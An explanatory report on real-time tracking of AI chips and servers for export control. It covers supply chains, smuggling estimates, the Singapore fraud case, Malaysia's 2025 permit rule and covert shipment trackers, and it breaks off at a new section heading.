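# Real-time tracking of AI chip and server shipments as an export control measure

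## How AI servers reach their buyers and what tracking them means

Real-time tracking of AI hardware is a proposed way of enforcing export controls. A government, or a company acting on its orders, would follow advanced AI chips from the factory to the data centre and learn of any diversion early enough to stop it. AI chips are processors built for the massive parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. Most advanced chips are shipped inside AI servers, which are computers that typically contain eight such chips and cost a few hundred thousand dollars each. The United States restricts who may have these chips, mainly to keep them from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, enforces the rules, which are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Tracking became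 a diplomatic matter in March 2025, when the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025).

By then BIS had expanded the rules in several steps. In October 2022 it controlled all chips above certain performance limits, mainly targeting China. In October 2023 it widened the controls and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), blocked sales to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes two more rules from the last days of the Biden administration and what happened to them. The AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. Exports to the first needed no licence, while BIS would likely approve licences for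 the second and refuse them for the third, which included China. The Due Diligence Rule, issued a day later, added customer vetting and reporting duties. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply in full with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it was withdrawing that rule and stopped enforcing it, but the Due Diligence Rule stayed. Until BIS imposed a licence requirement for Malaysia and Singapore in November 2026, a company in either country could therefore go on buying AI servers without a US licence, as long as neither it nor its parent was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

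### From the factory to the data centre

A server bound for a data centre in Malaysia, for example, starts with chips designed by Nvidia and made by a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan. Nvidia sells the chips to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, which mounts them in a chassis. The chips and chassis have serial numbers, but anyone who later wants to match chips to a chassis needs the builder's production records. The sale produces a purchase order and a commercial invoice, which lists the goods, price, seller and buyer.

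Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or from the builder. Others buy through a longer chain, described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). A few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, sell to small resellers scattered around the world, and the resellers sell to the customers. Each sale produces a new invoice between a different buyer and seller, but the server can change owner twice without moving.

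Next, a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport for others, collects the server but does not own it. If the server is leaving the United States, the exporter or the forwarder must first file Electronic Export Information, a declaration of the shipment's details, in a federal database called the Automated Export System, which returns a transaction number as proof of filing. BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can look up these filings. The airline issues an air waybill, or the shipping line a bill of lading, which lists the contents, the sender and the consignee (the intended recipient). The carrier also records tracking data by scanning the shipment at each handover. In Malaysia, the importer makes a customs declaration, a truck takes the server to the data centre, and staff there write a receiving report and enter the server in an inventory log.

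An inspector would want an inventory log more than any other document, but US rules mostly do not require one. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general recordkeeping duties leave these logs out. Only data centres in BIS's validated end-user programme, which lets approved operators receive controlled goods without individual licences, must keep them, and these operators report twice a year. Filings in the Automated Export System also miss many AI servers, because they cover only departures from the United States, and a builder may assemble servers in Taiwan and fly them straight to the buyer. US law still reaches such servers, because BIS claims authority over certain foreign-made goods that derive from American technology or software.

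The chain of custody, the record of who held an item at each step from maker to final user, exists only in pieces, in the files of half a dozen companies in several countries. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to close the gaps by having employees follow a production run in person and account for every sealed crate, which is expensive and open to abuse. Avellar and Grunewald think that tracing the full paper trail of every chip is not feasible. They propose tracing a random sample, limited to direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries.

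Part of the reason is that Nvidia and the server builder are not liable for what happens to the chips after a distributor or reseller sells them on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. BIS interprets "knowledge" broadly, so an exporter that sees warning signs in a transaction must ask questions and may not "self-blind" by avoiding the answers. The foreign reseller is also liable under US law, but American officials need the cooperation of the government where it operates to inspect its books, and forged papers can defeat a documentation check. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate such checks as low in effectiveness and useful mainly against less skilled smugglers.

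### One server, several addresses

US law distinguishes between exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another, such as from Singapore to Malaysia. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, even if the server does not move, as when a Malaysian data centre sells it to another Malaysian firm. Transit is passage through a country on the way to another in the same ship or aircraft. If the goods change ship or aircraft there, the term is transshipment. Under the EAR, a stopover does not make a country the destination, so a server flown from California through Kuala Lumpur to Jakarta is an export to Indonesia.

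Diversion is the transfer of controlled goods to a place or user that export rules do not allow. A server that reaches Malaysia lawfully and is then flown to China without a licence has been diverted by reexport. A server can also be diverted without leaving its rack if it passes to a forbidden owner.

Diversion is hard to spot because lawful sales of servers also often involve several addresses. The billing address belongs to whoever pays, the shipping address is where the forwarder delivers, and the people who use the chips may be in a third country because they can connect over the internet. For example, a cloud company might have its head office in Singapore, where its banks are, keep its servers in Malaysia, where land is cheaper, and rent them to customers anywhere.

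*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025. The chips were installed in Southeast Asian data centres and rented to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. US officials suspect that some were also physically sent to China. In an audit in late 2025, Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips but could not find the other 50,000. It later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of them, but gave no count. Megaspeed denies smuggling. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, ownership of the company passed to a newly formed Singaporean entity in November 2023, three weeks after BIS barred sales to companies headquartered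 in China, so suppliers shipped to it without a licence. An invoice to Singapore, a delivery in Malaysia and a user in China were all consistent with either lawful business or diversion.

### What a tracking system has to know

A system that tracks hardware has to establish which item each server is, where it is, who holds it and who will use it. Each of these facts requires different evidence.

A serial number on a label identifies a server only if nobody has moved the label to another machine. A secret key stored inside the chip is better proof, because the chip can use it to confirm its identity on request, which is called attestation. During shipping, a battery-powered tracker packed with the goods can report its own position by radio, but this locates the server only while the two are together. Once the chip is installed and running, some form of location verification can show where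 it is. Neither tool shows who owns the server, because ownership changes by contract and can change without the machine moving. It is even harder to establish what the server is used for. Officials can compare the buyer's declaration with its known line of business, but to learn more they would need to see what a cloud company's customers do.

Critics of tracking stress that a chip's location does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a server in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Location therefore cannot substitute for knowing the customer, but it can show whether a server has left the country it was sold to. Avellar and Grunewald propose separate tools for verifying location,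 user and use. They recommend a cheap automatic check on every chip, with video or physical inspections where something looks odd.

### How fast is real time?

Most records of the location of goods are made at a handover or on a set date, as with an air waybill, a receiving report or a half-yearly inventory. A courier's tracking page also shows only the last scan, although it looks live. A shipment tracker can report its position every few minutes or hours. Continuous monitoring would require an unbroken connection and an alarm that goes off as soon as a server leaves its route.

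How much of this enforcement needs depends on how long the goods stay within reach. Tracking is real-time, in the sense that matters here, if the authorities know where an item is soon enough to stop it before it leaves their jurisdiction. The condition is a sum:

time between reports + time to recognise the deviation + time to act < time the server remains within reach

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pallet of servers waits twelve hours in a cargo terminal in Kuala Lumpur for a flight to Hong Kong. The tracker reports every two hours, an analyst needs three hours to compare the position with the authorised route, and customs officers need four hours to find and hold the pallet. In the worst case this takes nine hours, so officers hold the pallet before the flight leaves. If the tracker reports only once a day, the worst case is 31 hours, and the pallet has already landed in Hong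 Kong.

If a server's declared destination is Malaysia, it is where it should be while it sits in a Malaysian cargo terminal, and its position becomes suspicious only after it takes off again. Even location reports every minute would not help. The authorities would need access to the booking for the next flight so that they could check it against a list of permitted destinations. They have more time if the server is already in a data centre, because someone has to switch it off, unbolt it, pack it and drive it to a port before it is out of reach. Delay-based location verification can also help at this stage. It sets an upper limit on how far a chip can be from a trusted computer by timing the chip's responses. Avellar and Grunewald describe it as a source of near-real-time information about chips in operation, but add that it offers little visibility during shipping and warehousing.

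### How many chips go astray

No public count of smuggled AI chips exists. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, senators asked repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that Huang could not or would not provide the information needed to assess the scale of the problem. The most detailed recent estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. In April 2026, the group estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The H100 is used here as a unit of computing power, so one newer chip counts as more than one H100. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity. The estimate excludes chips that stay abroad and serve Chinese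 customers remotely.

Epoch AI estimated the scale of smuggling in two ways, one based on diversion and the other on resale. The diversion estimate starts with cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI discounted these for allegations that may be false or overstated, then scaled them up to account for undetected cases. To do this, it guessed the share of smuggling that comes to light, drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The guess has a median of about 25% and a range from 10% to 80% (one of the report's notes puts the top at 60%). This produced a median estimate of 530,000. For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each might sell in a year, then added a margin for chips that bypass the vendors, which gave 700,000. The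 combined figure gives more weight to the diversion estimate but is closer to the resale estimate, because averaging two skewed distributions pushes the median up.

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the case list's total, which is a weakness because neither is settled. One covers servers from Super Micro, some of whose staff are awaiting trial on US charges of diverting $2.5 billion worth of them. The other covers the missing Megaspeed chips, and Nvidia disputes those allegations. Epoch AI allowed for this uncertainty by counting between half and all of the Super Micro servers and using a range for Megaspeed that starts at zero.

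Two earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, simulated two smuggling routes for 2024 in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, genuine cloud companies act as fronts, buy in bulk and reexport part of what they buy. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, extended the result to 2025. The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

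| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2024 and 2025 | H100 equivalents, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well but are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based the resale part of its estimate on the CNAS method.

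Customs statistics offer a different kind of check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling on this scale but does not prove it, because gaps can also arise for innocent reasons, such as one country recording where goods were made and the other where they were sent. Searching for individual shipments turns up far less. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in all, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that the available records mention explicitly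 and says its findings almost certainly understate the total. If the $3 billion estimate is roughly right, those records explicitly mention very few of the smuggled chips.

### Early proposals to follow every chip

The idea of tracking grew out of this gap in regulators' knowledge. In AI Forntiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. In 2024, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had already proposed combining delay-based checks with a central chip registry so that regulators could verify that chips were not in forbidden places. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts tracking chips on a par with controlling fissile material. It says states should know reliably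 where high-end AI chips are by monitoring shipments, tracking inventories and building geolocation into the hardware.

CNAS made the most specific legal suggestion in June 2025. BIS could use its existing powers to require a notice for every export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled chip, and it could make periodic proof that a chip is outside China a condition of importing it. The notices would cover servers that never enter the United States, which American export filings miss. They would not track chips in real time, and a smuggler would be unlikely to file one, but they would help expose a mismatch when a chip turns up with someone not named in any notice.

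## March to July 2025: the US request to Malaysia and the permit rule

The American request became public in late March 2025, when Zafrul Aziz, Malaysia's minister of investment, trade and industry, told the Financial Times that Washington was asking his government to "monitor every shipment that comes to Malaysia when it involves Nvidia chips". The United States wanted servers to reach the data centres they were meant for and "not suddenly move to another ship". According to The Star's *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations, monitor chip movements*, Zafrul added that the United States was also pressing its own companies to make sure chips arrived in the right place. He said enforcement was harder than it might sound.

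### Monitoring or tracking

Zafrul used the word "monitor"; "track" comes from journalists' paraphrases. Reuters' *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations under US pressure, FT reports* describes a demand that Malaysia "closely track the movement" of high-end chips entering the country. The Diplomat's *Malaysia to Tighten Chip Controls After Pressure From US, Report Says* refers to movement both into and out of the country. Gao and Hawkins, writing for Bloomberg, used "closely scrutinize". These are different tasks, because an official can scrutinise a shipment by reading its papers on arrival, but to follow chips in and out, someone has to record every arrival and compare it with later departures.

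All of these accounts rely on Zafrul rather than an American document, and none mentions trackers, position reports or how often Malaysia should check. On 5 May, Zafrul again described what Washington wanted, which was to be sure that certain chips were not shipped or smuggled onward, "including how it's used" (Malay Mail, 2025). He thus added the use of the chips to the list of American wishes, but still gave no method for monitoring them. The public record therefore shows a demand for oversight of shipments and for assurance about where servers end up, but no demand for live electronic tracking.

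But Malaysia could hardly meet the demand without real-time information, because officials can stop a sudden transfer to another ship only if they learn of it before the ship sails.

### Why Malaysia

Malaysia was building data centres very quickly, especially in Johor, the state next to Singapore. The Star reported that Johor had attracted more than $25 billion in 18 months from investors including Nvidia, Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The boom continued after the request. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that approved data centre investment rose from RM1.25 billion (ringgit) in 2021, or 0.4% of all approved investment, to RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, or 43.9%.

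Hardware imports rose just as steeply. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) relays figures that a user of the social network X took from Taiwanese government data. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells, in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. The imports from February to April equalled about an eighth of the revenue Nvidia expected for that quarter. The record month was April, so part of the increase came too late to explain the request. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gives $1.12 billion for January, already up 700% on a year earlier. The 3,400% in the headline compares April 2025 with 2023, when Malaysia imported very few GPUs.

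These figures are rough. TrendForce warns that Taiwan's trade agency publishes totals only for broad customs headings, and the heading for computers covers everything from cheap laptops to Nvidia's AI servers. A surge in imports could also mean either that a country is filling new data centres or that it is passing servers on to China. Only a count of the servers in the data centres, or good records of what left the country, could show which.

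Suspicion of the region had grown since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model it said matched the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Diplomat describes early February reports that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through third parties in countries including Malaysia and Singapore. DeepSeek has said it acquired its Nvidia chips before the controls applied, according to Fortune.

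Singapore drew attention first because customers billed there accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue. Fortune reports that goods shipped there accounted for only 1–2% of revenue, and a Singaporean minister told parliament the share was less than 1%. In early March, Singapore's government said that one group of suspect servers had gone to Malaysia.

### The Singapore fraud case

Singapore's police raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025 and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three of them with fraud, in a case involving about $390 million. On 3 March K Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). Officials thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips under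 US export control, and they did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia. The investigation began with an anonymous tip, not an American request.

Shanmugam said, "We have no visibility beyond our borders." He had asked the United States for documents because the suppliers were linked to it, and Malaysia for information because the servers went there. Each government could see only part of the chain of custody. Shanmugam also concluded that because each country could enforce only its own laws, all the countries along the chain would have to work together.

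In June 2025, prosecutors in the case asked for another eight weeks because the investigation was still at an early stage (Malay Mail, 2025). The next charges came in April 2026, when prosecutors accused the chief financial officer of Aperia International, a Singaporean company, of conspiring with its chief executive, Alan Wei, and its head of sales. By then, investigators had looked into 22 people and companies (Singapore Police Force, *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud*, 2026).

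Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), published on 1 July, gives the fullest version of the allegations. Between November 2023, a month after BIS widened its controls, and February 2025, the three Aperia executives allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. The remaining defendant, Li Ming, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life and allegedly told Super Micro that it would keep its servers and lease them to others. Prosecutors also charged Luxuriate Your Life and three Aperia companies, the first corporate defendants in the case. Police barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, which they say Wei bought partly with S$38 million from the fraud.

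Wei now faces 11 charges (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). He pleaded not guilty on 6 July, and his lawyer called the charges "misconceived" (Gao, *Singapore files new charges in Nvidia chip fraud case*). Shi Bingzhe became the fifth defendant on 13 November 2026 and faces 41 charges, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Shi held senior posts at two companies that acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. If each server held eight chips, that would be about 7,300 chips. Police say Shi had reason to believe that the servers came from fraud. Shi's case brought the total to five people and six companies, and AsiaOne reported no convictions. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

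Prosecutors chose fraud because Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, a position Shanmugam repeated in the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026). To win, they have to show what the buyers told the suppliers, but not where the servers are now. The police statements name no final destination, and more than a year and a half after Shanmugam asked where the servers had gone, the public still does not know. Singapore's authorities said in November 2026 that they had received "limited information or assistance" from US authorities in the 2025 investigation, according to Teoh.

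The allegations also show that an end-user declaration offers little assurance by itself. If the police are right, three large server makers accepted false declarations, in Aperia's case over 15 months.

### Tariffs and a draft rule

The United States gained leverage over Malaysia in spring 2025 by putting a 24% tariff on its goods. Malaysia sent negotiators to have the tariff removed or at least cut sharply. On 5 May Zafrul listed what the Americans wanted in return, with action on chip diversion first and Malaysian investment in the United States second, to offset a $25 billion American trade deficit with Malaysia. The two sides had met twice by 8 May, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US move to lift AI chip export curbs ‘good news’ for Malaysia* (2025). The talks led to a trade agreement in October 2025.

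A second threat emerged on 4 July, when Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand. Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025) reprints the story, which is based on accounts from unnamed people familiar with the draft. The rule was meant to stop China from obtaining chips through intermediaries in the two countries. Companies would have needed US licences to ship there, but those headquartered in the United States and a few dozen friendly countries could have kept shipping without one for a few months after the rule was published. Other exemptions would have protected supply chains, since many chip companies use factories in Southeast Asia for steps such as packaging, which encases a finished chip for use in a device.

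Officials planned to publish the restriction together with the formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had already stopped enforcing. The draft did not settle what security conditions foreign data centres would have to meet, and Bloomberg's sources said it could still change. BIS did not impose a licence requirement for Malaysia until November 2026.

Under a licence requirement, American officials would have judged each buyer before the servers left, whereas the monitoring Zafrul described does not restrict the sale and relies on Malaysia to notice any problem afterwards. The draft therefore suggests that Malaysia's promises had not satisfied the US government, as Bloomberg also concluded.

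### Malaysia's answers

Malaysia's first answer came on 6 March, when Zafrul told the upper house of parliament that police, customs, the communications regulator and "parties from the United States" were investigating. He said there were so far no findings or reports that the chips had come from Singapore to Malaysia, according to Media Selangor's *No finding, report on Malaysia’s link in Nvidia chip fraud case* (2025). Singapore's minister had said on 3 March that the servers went to Malaysia.

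By late March, Zafrul had changed his answer, saying that investigators had no evidence that the chips had arrived at the Malaysian data centre that had supposedly bought them. This did not rule out diversion. The servers may never have entered Malaysia, but they may also have entered and gone somewhere else.

Zafrul also told the Financial Times that he and the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, had set up a task force to tighten the rules for data centres. His ministry, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI), had already announced the task force on 25 February, the day before the raids in Singapore. Media Selangor reported that its original purpose was to work on investment projections and the problems of a growing industry, such as energy use and infrastructure. It took on chips later, and the reports do not mention any power to inspect servers or follow shipments.

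In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. Even perfect tracking of shipments would have missed this, because no chip had to leave the country. MITI said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. According to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), it added that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia. It also offered to help any government that needed assistance in monitoring trade in sensitive goods, though it had no permit records for these servers to share.

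Zafrul repeated the denial at a press conference in mid-July, the week the permit rule came out. Malaysia had yet to find any evidence of large-scale smuggling, according to Free Malaysia Today's *No evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul*. He thought the surge in demand from data centres might have raised suspicion abroad. His statement deserves limited weight because nobody had needed a permit to send an AI server out of Malaysia until that week, so the ministry had few records that could have revealed smuggling. Juniewicz later found that China had recorded far more server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 than Malaysia had recorded as exports.

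### The permit rule of 14 July 2025

Malaysia controls sensitive exports through the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Anyone who exports, transships or transits goods on the act's Strategic Items List needs a strategic trade permit. AI chips were not on the list, which is why MITI said in March that the servers in the Singapore case had not violated the act.

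On 14 July, ten days after the report on the American draft, MITI closed part of this gap without changing the list. It used section 12 of the act, a "catch-all" clause for unlisted goods that could be misused. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of these chips required a strategic trade permit, with immediate effect. The ministry described the measure as a way to close regulatory gaps while it considered adding the chips to the list.

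The legal text is MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025). It defines an advanced AI chip mainly by its total processing performance, which is calculated as follows:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 150 trillion multiply-and-adds per second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is just enough to be covered. A chip that scores 1,600 or more is also covered if its performance per square millimetre is high enough. Somewhat weaker data centre chips fall into a second band. The directive also applies to any computer that contains a covered chip,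 including AI servers.

Anyone who wants to send such a chip abroad, transship it or bring it in transit must notify MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days in advance, but only if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will use it in a "restricted activity". The act defines this as supporting the development, production, use or spread of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or doing business with people who do. If the authorities let the shipment proceed, the person applies for a permit and attaches a reexport licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's product classification.

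The condition makes the rule much narrower than the announcement. If a trader sells servers to a Chinese internet company that wants to train a chatbot, the sale may well violate US law, but it is not a restricted activity unless the buyer has some link to weapons programmes. In *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim &amp; Partners concludes that, on a plain reading of the directive, someone who neither knows of nor has reason to suspect a weapons link need not give notice. It adds that MITI might still insist on notice in every case. The firm also points out that the directive covers advanced AI chips from any country, while the announcement refers only to American ones.

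MITI's instructions to companies support the wider reading. According to the *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, a company should fill in an assessment form if its product meets the technical limits or if the company cannot tell whether it does. The instructions for this step do not mention weapons. The secretariat then decides whether the shipment needs a permit. A careful company will probably send the form every time. In court, however, a defendant could rely on the narrower wording of the act and the directive.

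Failing to give notice is a crime. An individual who does so knowingly faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both, and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. The maximum penalties are halved for those who act without knowledge or intent. The rule also applies in Malaysia's free zones. The guideline's warning signs include goods sent to a free zone with no clear onward destination and large purchases by new or unknown companies.

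The measure was supposed to be temporary, but a year later, in July 2026, Malaysia reported it to the World Trade Organization as a current licensing requirement for exports of "unlisted" strategic goods (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026).

### The permit rule against the request

Zafrul said Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every incoming shipment, but the permit rule applies when chips leave or pass through the country. Teoh confirms that, as of November 2026, Malaysia did not require a licence to import AI chips. An importer still files an ordinary customs declaration, but the trade ministry does not approve the purchase or find out in advance which data centre the servers are for. The ministry therefore has no list of arrivals of its own to check departures against.

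The rule covers almost none of the request's second part, that servers should reach the right data centre. Nobody has to report that a server has arrived, and a sale from one Malaysian company to another needs no permit as long as the server stays in the country. According to Teoh, data centres also do not have to tell the government who their end users are.

The rule comes closest to meeting the US request on the last point, the sudden move to another ship. An exporter who files the form gives officials a month to look into the shipment, whereas a pallet might spend only hours in a cargo terminal. Officials learn the chip model and quantity, the end user's name and address, the ports, the expected dates and the carrier. They can also see whether the exporter has permission from the country of origin, so a missing American licence should stand out. This lets Malaysia support US export controls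 without judging the American rules itself.

However, the form does not help officials follow the goods. It has no field for serial numbers, so an inspector could not use it to tell whether the servers in a crate are the ones that MITI assessed. It has a field for a tracking or air waybill number, "if any", but the airline may well not have issued one a month before departure. Even with a number, officials would see only the carrier's scans, and no part of the procedure produces a live position. Companies with an approved internal compliance programme can apply for one permit to cover several shipments, which would give officials even less detail about each.

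A smuggler would not file, so officials would have to find the servers by other means, such as a tip, an X-ray or a suspicious invoice, before the next flight. The rule helps once they have found the servers. Before July 2025, a customs officer who found honestly labelled Nvidia servers on their way to Hong Kong had no ground under the Strategic Trade Act to hold them simply because they were AI servers. Now the officer can ask to see a permit, although a trader might answer that the directive never required one. The seizure at Kuala Lumpur airport in October 2026 showed more clearly what officers at a transit hub can do.

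When Megaspeed came under renewed scrutiny in November 2026, the permit rule had been in force for 16 months, but the permits had apparently not given MITI enough information to determine whether any of the chips brought into Malaysia had left again, and whether they had done so legally. The ministry said it was still checking with customs.

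## August 2025: trackers hidden in shipments and what tracking every shipment would take

Malaysia's permit rule required paperwork but gave officials no way to track servers. In August 2025, a month after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to end up in China. The story, which The Citizen reprinted as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, relies on two people with direct knowledge of the tactic and five others who work in the server supply chain, all unnamed.

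The trackers went only into selected shipments already under investigation. According to the sources, BIS is typically involved, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may take part. The five people in the supply chain knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips, but did not know who installed them or at what point on the route. Most trackers were in the packaging. One shipment of Dell servers in 2024 had large trackers on the boxes, some about the size of a smartphone, and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

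No agency confirmed the story. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations declined to comment, and the Commerce Department did not reply. Dell said it was "not aware" of any such government initiative, and Super Micro said it does not disclose its security practices. Nvidia said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," according to Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Nvidia's denial does not contradict the story, which attributes the trackers to the authorities. The basic claim is credible because people on both sides of the law described the same devices; two of the five supply-chain sources were resellers of controlled chips in China. Some traders in diverted servers look for the devices. Reuters could not find out how often the agencies had used trackers in chip cases, or when they started.

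The tactic is decades old. In 1985, US customs officers intercepted a crate of export-controlled equipment from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it. They had a search warrant, but agents sometimes act with only administrative approval. The legal position abroad is more complicated.

The sources said the trackers help build cases against people who profit from diversion. Location reports can arrive late for that purpose, because a report placing the servers in China is still evidence two weeks after they got there. To stop diversion, officials would need reports in real time, even for shipments that nobody had yet singled out.

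### How a shipment tracker works

A shipment tracker first has to find its position. Outdoors it uses navigation satellites, each of which broadcasts its own location and the exact time. The tracker measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get the distance:

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × error of the tracker's clock

The tracker needs signals from four satellites because its clock is cheap and imperfect. A clock error of a millionth of a second changes every distance by 300 metres. Three distances would be enough with a perfect clock, but the fourth gives the tracker the extra equation it needs to solve for the clock error as well as its three coordinates. Under an open sky, the result is usually accurate to within several metres.

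Satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and a warehouse's metal roof can block them. If that happens, the tracker can detect nearby mobile phone masts and look up their locations in a database. This may be accurate to a few hundred metres in a city but only to several kilometres in the countryside. The tracker can also identify nearby Wi-Fi routers and measure their signal strength. This works indoors and can narrow the position to tens of metres, but only if the database lists the routers' correct locations.

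The tracker then has to send its position to someone, usually over the mobile network. Brennan (2023), in *Exception for Lithium Battery Powered Data Loggers / Cargo Tracking Devices*, lists 114 devices used in air cargo, and those with rechargeable lithium-ion batteries are mostly satellite trackers with a mobile connection. A tracker without a connection can store its positions and send them later, which lets investigators reconstruct the route but gives no warning.

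Steel shipping containers block all of these signals, so a tracker usually needs an antenna on the outside. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2010), an audit for Congress, describes one solution that the US Department of Homeland Security tested in the 2000s. A sensor inside the container sent messages by short-range radio to a tag on the outside, which relayed them.

Each report also uses some of the battery. To take invented figures, a tracker that needs half a watt for one minute to find and send its position uses 30 joules per report. A 10 watt-hour battery holds 36,000 joules, enough for 1,200 reports. It would last about four days with a report every five minutes, 50 days with hourly reports and more than three years with daily reports, although standby power would shorten these times. Many trackers save energy by reporting much less often when they are not moving.

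### Batteries and radios on aircraft

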